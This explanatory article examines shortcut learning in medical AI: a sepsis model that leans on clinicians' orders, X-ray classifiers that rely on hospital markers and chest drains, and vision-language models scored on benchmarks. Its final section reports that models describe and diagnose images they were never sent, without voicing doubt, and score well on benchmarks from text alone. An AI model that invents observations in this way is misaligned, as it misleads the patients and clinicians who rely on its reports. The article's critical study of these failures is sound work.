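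Timing can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The orders enter the patient's record, the model's score rises enough to trigger an alert at 12:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 1:00. A test that counts any alert before 1:00 as a success will credit the model with 40 minutes' warning, even though the doctor learned nothing from the alert.

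### Scores before treatment begins

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from cases like this. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same medical centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood during sepsis, as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria.

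They then scored the model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off.

| Scores that counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, about 5% of the hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis, roughly the same share as among all the hospitalisations, so the alerts were no better than picking patients at random.

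Kamran and colleagues suspect that the model's use of antibiotics as an input contributed to the result. Diagnostic orders seem to have mattered even more. The AUC fell to 0.53 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first blood culture, but was still 0.61 when they counted only scores from before the first fluids. Doctors often order a blood culture because they already suspect sepsis. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that some of the model's data probably encode that suspicion, perhaps unintentionally. The orders are therefore a shortcut that doesn't help find patients whom nobody already suspects of having sepsis.

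Part of the decline occurs because less data is available early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate this effect from the Epic model's reliance on clinicians' behaviour, the researchers built a simple model that ignored orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that model is a fair guide, the difficulty of predicting early accounts for more than half of the Epic model's drop of 0.15, and reliance on clinicians' behaviour accounts for the rest.

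The scoring method may also have pushed the last figure, 0.47, below 0.5, because it used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. A patient who never developed sepsis and never received any of the orders had a whole stay to reach a high score, while a patient with sepsis might have had only a few hours. The figure therefore shows that the model gave little or no useful warning before clinicians acted at this hospital, but not that it ranked patients backwards.

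### How treatment changes the outcome

Treatment can also distort a label by changing what happens to the patient. In the best-known example, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015, a 1990s project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the models learned from patients' records that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia.

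The pattern in the records was real. Doctors knew that pneumonia was especially dangerous for people with asthma and often sent them straight to intensive care, where they did better than the average patient. The label recorded whether patients died after receiving that care, but the decision to admit someone depends on the risk they would face without it.

Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, and that patients with asthma would die at a rate of 20% with ordinary care but 5% in intensive care. If all the patients with asthma go to intensive care, their recorded death rate will be 5%, and an accurate model will rank them as the safest patients. A hospital that relied on the model might send them home, where their risk would be at least 20%. A test on past records would not reveal the danger, because the patients with asthma in those records had received intensive care.

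The developers found the problem because this model consisted of rules that people could read. They had also trained a neural network, which was more accurate but harder to inspect. They decided the network was too risky to use on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern about asthma and might have learned others they did not know about.

The same thing can happen with sepsis. If prompt antibiotics stop an infection before any organ fails, the patient never meets the criteria for sepsis, and the records show no sepsis. An early alarm for that patient would have been right, but a test against the records would count it as a false alarm.

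### Epic's reply

In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports Epic's response to the 2021 study. The company said the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration with a low threshold, which would suit a rapid-response team that wanted to flag more possible cases. It said attending doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms. Epic also said hospitals have to tune the model before they use it.

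The threshold cannot explain the low AUC, because AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, regardless of where a hospital sets the alert. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases. A committee at the Michigan hospital had chosen a threshold of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

The argument about tuning has more support. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Here the patients differed between hospitals, whereas a model that reads X-rays can fail at a new hospital because it relied on cues in the images. External validations of the sepsis model have produced AUCs between 0.47 and 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level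 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of that range reflects differences in definitions and timing, but Michigan's result clearly does not apply to every hospital.

Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. This is its strongest argument, because the model is meant to find such patients. Whether the alerts would have helped them depends on how staff responded to the other alerts, which researchers cannot determine from past records.

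A randomised study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, found evidence in favour of an Epic sepsis alert. In the study, published in 2022, emergency department patients whose clinicians could see the alert received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who had usual care. Even a model that ranks patients poorly may help if it prompts busy staff to reassess a patient at the right moment. But the study covered only one emergency department, and the alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so part of the benefit may have come from how the hospital organised its response.

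Another hospital found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after it introduced an alert based on the model. Dutta and colleagues consider this evidence weak. The hospital compared patients before and after the change and used billing codes to identify sepsis. If the rollout led staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases would fall even if the alert saved nobody.

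### The second version

Epic released a new version of the model in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of a single formula, and hospitals train it on their own patients' data. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, citing company documents, that Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders.

The new version also predicts a different label, Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on suspected infection and failing organs. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic says this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. Sepsis-3 appeared in 2016, after the period covered by the original training data but two years before the first version's release.

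The new version is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Two of the researchers, Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, had also worked on the critical 2021 study. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. For the cases it caught, the median warning time before that order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the sites.

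The alerts themselves may have biased these results. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. Staff at the four health systems were already seeing the alerts, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order both. The patient would then meet half of the definition, and the alert could be counted as correct partly because of the orders it prompted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version came into use.

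The study by Dutta and colleagues avoids this problem because clinicians never saw the scores. It covered 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's rules and 0.85 under the CDC's definition. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that the alerts alone explain the improvement.

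The number of false alarms has hardly changed. The table compares the first version's results at Michigan with the second version's at Mass General Brigham, at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms.

| Per 1,000 encounters | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 2, Mass General Brigham, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 66 | 29 |
| Cases flagged | 22 | 24 |
| Cases missed | 44 | 5 |
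| False alarms | 159 | 188 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 12% | 11% |

The second version missed far fewer cases, but the comparison overstates the improvement. The two studies defined sepsis differently, and 68% of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits by patients who went home without being admitted. Most of those patients were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75, and the threshold that worked best for them would have flagged more than a third of them.

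The new version may also still depend on clinicians' suspicion. At Mass General Brigham, its AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers excluded scores from after the first lactate order, although it did not fall when they excluded scores from after the first order for blood cultures or for intravenous antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that performance before clinical recognition did not decline significantly. The lactate analysis may have covered a sicker group of patients, who are harder to rank, but the result deserves more attention than the researchers give it.

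Treatment also still shapes the label. Under Sepsis-3, a patient can count as a case only if someone tested and treated them for an infection. The definition may also date the onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The new model's median warning before that point was 3.4 hours at Mass General Brigham and between 1.9 and 10.3 hours at the other four health systems. Eight cases are a small sample, and sepsis is easier to spot in a written case than on a busy ward. Still, a model can give a warning before the labelled onset but after the point when clinicians would have recommended antibiotics.

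Neither of the 2026 studies tested whether the second version saves lives. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health-care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

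## Chest X-ray classifiers that relied on cues unrelated to disease

Hospitals have more scans than their clinicians can read, so many developers have trained software to detect disease in chest X-rays. These classifiers take the whole image as input, and nobody specifies which parts of it should count, whereas the developers of Epic's sepsis model picked its inputs from the patient's record.

### How an image classifier learns

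A digital X-ray is a grid of brightness values. The classifier is a neural network, a long formula that turns those values into a probability, such as the probability that the patient has pneumonia. The formula contains millions of adjustable numbers (about 7 million in DenseNet-121, the network used in most of the studies below). Developers usually start with a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs, then train it on labelled X-rays. The labels often come from software that searches radiologists' reports for mentions of each disease.

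For each X-ray, the training procedure compares the network's prediction with the label and calculates a loss, which is small for a good prediction and large for a confident mistake. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The procedure then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over thousands of images. A shadow on the lung and a letter in the corner of the image affect training only through how much they help reduce the loss.

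Suppose a developer combines 42,396 X-rays from a hospital where 34.2% show pneumonia with 112,120 from a hospital where 1.2% do. A network that predicted the overall rate of 10.3% for every image would have an average loss of 0.331. If it learned only to tell the hospitals apart and predicted each hospital's rate for its images, its loss would fall by about a third, to 0.224, without the network learning anything about pneumonia.

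### Pneumonia models moved between hospitals

Those numbers come from a real dataset. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for external validation. The table shows each model's AUC on images from patients who were not in its training data.

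| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A developer who trained a model on images from both hospitals and tested it in the usual way would report the combined score of 0.931. But the same model scored only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. Recognising the hospital helps to rank patients from different hospitals but not patients from the same one. Ranking patients only by their hospital scored 0.861 on the combined test, because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH.

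Combining the hospitals made the model's internal score a bad guide to its performance elsewhere, although it still had the highest AUC of the three models in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

To isolate the effect of the hospital cue, Zech and colleagues built five groups of 20,000 patients, each drawn half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Pneumonia affected 5% of each group overall, and only its split between the hospitals varied. When the rates were equal, the model's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same two hospitals (the internal test) and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Choosing between these models by internal AUC alone would therefore have favoured the one that performed worse in Indiana.

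A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but it could also identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

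Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers noticed the scanner difference only after looking through the images themselves.

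These experiments do not establish which cues the pneumonia models used. Images from different hospitals were also labelled differently. Those from Mount Sinai were labelled positive for pneumonia when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, so cues that identified the hospital predicted how images were labelled as well as illness.

### Text markers and image borders in COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, researchers reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them had taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way on two datasets. The first combined 408 positive images,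 mostly from websites and figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. The second drew both kinds of image from the region of Valencia in Spain, so they expected it to contain fewer shortcuts.

Networks trained on one dataset scored above 0.99 on new images from that dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other. Guessing would score 0.5, so they lost about half or more of their advantage over chance. Scores dropped in the same way for simpler networks, and when X-rays were counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The second result makes it unlikely that the drop came from infected patients whose lungs looked normal.

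Maps of the image regions that most influenced the predictions often highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image and the letters that mark left and right. The researchers edited the images to test these cues. In one negative X-ray, replacing the text marker with one from a positive X-ray raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. The reverse swap lowered the probability for the positive X-ray only from almost 100% to about 99%, so other features of that image must also have supported the prediction. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, also raised the predicted odds.

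Some of these cues could still help a model at a new hospital. In both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. If COVID-19 patients were more often men in both places, for example, recognising men could improve a model's predictions at the new hospital too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the performance that remained at the new hospital depended on shortcuts.

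In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave says that clinical use of these models was probably rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one model had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research. His colleague Joseph Janizek adds that such a system may appear to work well on a few X-rays, and that its problems become clear only over many images.

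### Chest drains and patients who have already had treatment

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network that detected pneumothorax in the NIH images with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist noticed that many of the cases the network missed had no drain. He then checked all the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

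An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. A drain is a sign that someone has already made the diagnosis, like the doctors' orders in the sepsis model's data. A test at another hospital may not expose the problem, since other hospitals use drains too. Zech and colleagues warned that models of this kind may generalise well to new hospitals and still be of little use to doctors. In an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains, such a model might miss the disease.

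A difference between subgroups does not prove that the network used the drains, because untreated cases might simply be harder to see. In the same study, a network for hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, with no known shortcut involved. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence. In two datasets, a model was consistently more confident that a patient had a pneumothorax when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the condition.

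### Hiding the lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tested classifiers by hiding the part of the image that a doctor would examine. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and five conditions, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and effusion (fluid around the lungs). They prepared the images in five ways:

- the full image
- the lungs hidden along their exact outline
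- the lungs hidden by a rectangle
- only the lungs visible, along their exact outline
- only the rectangle visible

The rectangle was necessary because an outline still shows the shape of the lungs. The researchers trained a separate set of networks on each version and tested each set on all five.

Hiding the lungs reduced the networks' performance surprisingly little. Networks tested on the same kind of image they were trained on had an AUC for effusion between 0.85 and 0.93, even when the rectangle containing the lungs was hidden. For pneumonia, networks trained and tested with the rectangle hidden still scored at least 0.74. A simple formula that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks were using information beyond those three facts.

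This shows that the rest of the image contains useful information, but a network trained on full images might not use it. The researchers therefore tested those networks on the masked images. For all five conditions, the networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. On images showing only the exact outline of the lungs, they performed close to or below chance for three conditions.

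Some of the information outside the lung outline is legitimate evidence of disease, because the heart lies partly outside it and the fluid in an effusion can too. Lungs cut out against a black background also look unlike anything in the training images, which could lower any network's score. But when the researchers gradually enlarged the hidden area, the AUC for most conditions fell sharply only after most of the image was hidden. For pneumonia, it stayed above chance until the whole image was hidden.

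They also asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 of the images. The images with the lungs hidden included 35 cases of disease, and he found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. He was only one reader, and he found even the full images difficult without more information about the patient. But his results suggest that the networks were not using signs that a doctor would recognise.

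### Why the glaucoma test looked clean

The same researchers repeated the masking test on 1,345 photographs of the retina, with networks that detected glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for glaucoma by comparing the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with that of the cup, a hollow in the disc's centre.

This time the scores dropped when the disc was hidden, as they should. The AUC was 0.68 for full photographs and 0.78 when only the disc was visible. It fell to 0.58 when the researchers hid the disc along its outline and to 0.44, slightly worse than chance, when they hid it with a rectangle.

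A network can also misuse the disc by relying on its overall size, which is not a sign of glaucoma but may be correlated with the diagnosis in a particular dataset. To test for this, the researchers enlarged the masks for only one group of images at a time, either the healthy eyes or the eyes with glaucoma. In one version, the AUC of the networks trained on the disc alone rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement, so their outputs depended on size.

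The masking scores had not revealed this because size is a property of the disc itself, so hiding the disc removes both the shortcut and the real sign. A network that measures the disc's size and one that compares the cup with the disc will both fail when the disc is hidden, and both can succeed when only the disc is visible.

The size test is also limited, because enlarging a mask moves an artificial edge that ordinary photographs do not have. The test shows that these networks can use size, but not how much a classifier of full photographs relies on it. A classifier that does rely on size could work less well for some populations, because the typical size of the disc varies between them.

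### Why heat maps cannot settle the matter

A heat map colours each part of an image according to how much it influenced the prediction. *Mask of Truth* made its heat maps with SHAP, which hides patches of the image and measures how the output changes. SHAP can expose an obvious shortcut. In X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, it sometimes highlighted a pacemaker as well as the heart, which suggests that the network used both.

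However, a heat map shows only where the evidence is. In the glaucoma photographs, SHAP highlighted the optic disc, which is equally consistent with a network that compares the cup with the disc and one that measures the disc's size.

Heat maps are also poor at finding cues that are spread across the whole image, such as the noise of a particular scanner. Each map covers one prediction, and noise that affects every patch does not stand out in it. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a detector by Bassi and Attux that first separated the lungs from the rest of the X-ray. Its heat maps matched the areas that radiologists considered important, but further experiments showed bias from the dataset.

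Heat maps are more useful for suggesting what a classifier might rely on than for confirming it. DeGrave and colleagues used them to choose which parts of the image to edit, and the edits showed whether those parts affected the classifier's predictions.

### What each test can reveal

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Images from new hospitals | Cues that work only in the original data | Cues that work in many hospitals, such as chest drains |
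| Masking | Reliance on information outside the relevant region | Shortcuts inside the region, such as the size of the optic disc |
| Comparing subgroups | Groups of patients for whom the model does badly | Groups that nobody has labelled, and the reason for a difference |
| Editing a single cue | Whether that cue changes the prediction | Cues that nobody has thought of |
| Searching stored representations | Information that the network retains, such as a patient's sex | Whether the classifier uses that information |

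To compare subgroups, someone must first identify them. Experts can list them in advance but will leave out any they did not foresee. A reviewer can look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did with chest drains, but may miss subtle ones.

A computer can also group similar images using the list of numbers that the network calculates for each image just before giving its answer. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the pneumothorax cases. Drains were present in 17% of cases in the group with the most errors and 84% of cases in the group with the fewest. The method did not usefully separate the subgroups in a set of bone X-rays.

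*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that hospital records often omit the technical image properties that cause errors, so nobody can compare subgroups by them. Grouping the stored representations may not help either, because training encourages a network to discard variation irrelevant to its task. An image property could therefore cause errors without leaving a clear trace in the representation.

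### Do large pre-trained models inherit the problem?

Developers increasingly start with a large model that someone else has trained on a very large set of images. They use it to convert each X-ray into a stored representation and train a small classifier on these representations. A shortcut in the representations could affect every classifier that uses them.

In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of patients' sex, age and race in the representations of seven pre-trained models, some trained on ordinary images and some on medical ones. They applied 13 detection methods to about 2,000 X-rays from one collection, then repeated the analysis with four models on about 1,500 X-rays from another. In every model, at least some of the methods detected each attribute.

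The evidence is weaker than it first appears. Three of the 13 methods reported a shortcut in every test on artificial data that contained none. Of the other ten, no more than half detected any given attribute in any one model. Between three and five detected sex in the first collection, and two or three did in the second. For age and race, the count was three or four in the first collection and two in the second.

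A classifier may also ignore information in its representation. The study therefore shows that pre-trained models can give classifiers information they could use as a shortcut, but does not show that the resulting diagnoses depend on sex, age or race. Cajas and colleagues do cite earlier research in which models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger differences in performance between groups.

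Pre-training data may also affect how much a network relies on shortcuts. Sourget and colleagues cite a comparison in which networks first trained on ordinary photographs were more affected by shortcuts than networks first trained on radiology images. Both performed about equally well, so a developer could not have chosen between them from the usual scores.

### Attempts to remove shortcuts

In *Mask of Truth*, the obvious remedy of training networks on only the lungs did not make them work well on X-rays from outside PadChest, the collection used for training. On 22,004 X-rays from the NIH collection, networks trained on only the area inside the exact outline of the lungs had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on full images, and did better only for pneumothorax. Networks trained with the rectangle containing the lungs hidden had AUCs between 0.52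 and 0.58 on the same X-rays, which suggests that many of the cues outside the lungs were specific to PadChest.

Balancing the data worked better in Zech and colleagues' experiment. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, recognising the hospital no longer helped the model predict pneumonia, and the internal and Indiana scores were almost the same. The balanced model also had the highest Indiana score of the five, although the small number of cases there makes the ranking uncertain. But developers can balance data only for cues that someone has identified and recorded, and doing so may mean discarding many images.

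Deleting a cue from the stored representation is less reliable. Cajas and colleagues cite research in which representations still grouped people by a protected attribute after researchers had removed the apparent bias. Their software includes six methods for reducing shortcuts and repeats the detection tests afterwards, which gives developers a chance to notice when a method has failed.

Other researchers try to guide what the network learns. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) describes one method that adjusts statistically for confounding factors and another that trains the network on records of where radiologists looked. Training on these records could help a network use the right region, but the glaucoma test shows why that may not be enough.

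Developers can also check the data before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks designed to detect particular cues, such as image sharpness, and tested whether those networks could tell positive from negative COVID-19 images. The networks could do so in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. A clean result applies only to the cues that the detectors look for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers a broader set of automatic checks.

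Janizek says existing techniques for weakening the link between a cue and a disease fail when the link is perfect, as it was in many of the COVID-19 datasets. Developers then cannot tell from the data whether a network has learned to recognise the disease or the source of the images, and they have to collect different data.

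## Medical models that answer questions about images they were not shown

Vision-language models, such as recent versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, accept pictures and text together and reply in sentences, so a user can upload a scan and ask what is wrong. The model converts the picture into lists of numbers, one for each small patch, and processes them alongside the words of the question. Developers commonly start with a language model already trained on a large amount of text, then train it on pictures with questions and answers, adjusting it to make the right answer more probable. If the model can predict the answer from the words alone, this training does little to make it use the picture.

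Developers cite a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for scoring and comparing models, as evidence that it can read scans. MedXpertQA-MM has 2,000 questions about clinical images, each with five options. ReXVQA, the largest benchmark for chest X-rays, has about 696,000 questions. The share of questions a model gets right is a proxy for the target, which is the ability to interpret images. Some developers have claimed scores above those of human experts.

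A simple way to test the proxy is to remove the images and ask the same questions. This goes further than the masking tests on X-ray classifiers, which hid only part of each image.

### Descriptions of images that did not exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), all at Stanford University, first tested how models respond when an image is missing. They assembled 200 questions that refer to an image and sent them to the models without any images. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin conditions, birds and licence plates. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?"

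The researchers call a reply a mirage if it describes the absent image without expressing doubt or mentioning that nothing was attached. GPT-5 sorted the replies, although it was also one of the models tested. Every model produced mirages, on average more than 60% of the time. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025, and later models may behave differently. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to 90–100%.

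The models gave detailed answers about the missing images. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a stroke from a brain scan and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed structures that would support its answer.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without attaching any, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most frequent single results, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them. Common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt encouraged such answers by asking for a final diagnosis and falsely stating that one image was attached.

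### When an upload fails

The false statement in that prompt imitated a line that software can add to a message when a user attaches a file. Suppose a patient photographs a mole and sends the photo to a medical chatbot. The upload fails, but the software still adds the line for one attachment. The model may then reply that the mole looks like a melanoma and describe its uneven border. The answer looks ordinary, so the patient has no reason to suspect that the model never received the photo. If another program puts the diagnosis into a report, the doctor who reads it may not find out either.

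Asadi and colleagues found fewer mirages in the companies' consumer apps than when they accessed the same models through developer interfaces. The apps probably have some protection, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" brought the mirages back. The study measured how models respond to a missing image, not how often images go missing in a clinic.

Ordinary software could prevent the simplest version of this failure by checking that a file has arrived before the model answers. That check would not help if the model received the picture but did not use it. For that case, Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing the model's answers with and without the picture. They report that a system of cardiac models with checks of this kind produced no mirages and kept its diagnostic accuracy. Matching answers do not prove a fault, however, because the picture may have confirmed what the text already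 suggested.

### Benchmark scores without images

The researchers next gave four models six benchmarks, three of them medical. Each model answered the questions once with the images or video frames and once without them, and was not told that anything was missing. The researchers define the mirage score as the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages by benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

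The mirage score counts lucky guesses, so it overstates how informative the text is. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right with images and 45% without, for a mirage score of 75% (45/60). If each question has four options, random guessing would get 25% right, so the model would still have a mirage score of 42% (25/60) if it learned nothing from the text. Subtracting chance from both accuracies gives (45 − 25) / (60 − 25), or 57%.

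The distortion is greater for yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 70% with images and 50% by guessing at random without them has a mirage score of 71% (50/70). All 430 questions the researchers used from VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, were yes-or-no questions, so chance may account for part of the high average on medical benchmarks.

For three of the models, Asadi and colleagues also published the number of questions answered correctly without images, so the same correction can be applied to real results. The table assumes five options per question. MicroVQA is a benchmark of microscope images.

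| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | After allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
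| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

Even after the correction, every model did clearly better than chance without the images. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and gained 39.9 percentage points with them, which conflicts with the paper's claim that accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them for every model and benchmark. The counts may come from a separate run. If they are right, the model with the best scores on these two benchmarks also gained the most from the images.

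Some of the accuracy without images may come from memory. The instructions in both runs named the benchmark, and naming it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images in a separate check. The researchers suggest that models learn the patterns of a dataset, and sometimes its actual test questions, from public copies in their training data.

### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

To find out how much a benchmark's wording can reveal about its answers, the researchers trained a language model that cannot process images. They used a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA's public training set, with the X-rays removed. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

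On questions held back from training, this model beat every frontier model in the comparison, including some at least a hundred times larger. It also outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations referred to features of X-rays it had never received, and some were indistinguishable from the benchmark's reference explanations.

The comparison with radiologists favours the model, because it had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source. It had learned which answers tend to go with which wording, which would not help with a real patient. Its success shows that a model can get a record score on ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray, so a high score cannot establish that ability. It does not show that the frontier models answered in the same way.

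Benchmark designers already try to remove questions that a model can answer from the text alone. A common method is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess, then discard the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues tested this method on GPT-5.1. The model was less accurate on all three benchmarks when it was told the images were missing and asked to guess than when the images were left out without warning. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without the warning in 23 subjects and worse in five.

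The researchers think the model works in two different ways and uses hidden patterns in the benchmark only when it proceeds as though an image were there. They acknowledge that they inferred this from scores, and the warning may have affected the answers in some other way. Whatever the explanation, asking this model to guess did not reveal all the questions it could answer without an image.

### Do models ignore the images they do have?

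A high score without images is strong evidence against a benchmark, but much weaker evidence about how a model behaves when it has the image. The model that gets 60 of 100 questions right with images and 45 without may answer 45 from the text every time and use the picture only for the other 15. Or it may read the picture for all 60 and answer from the text only when there is no picture. Both would produce the same two scores. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

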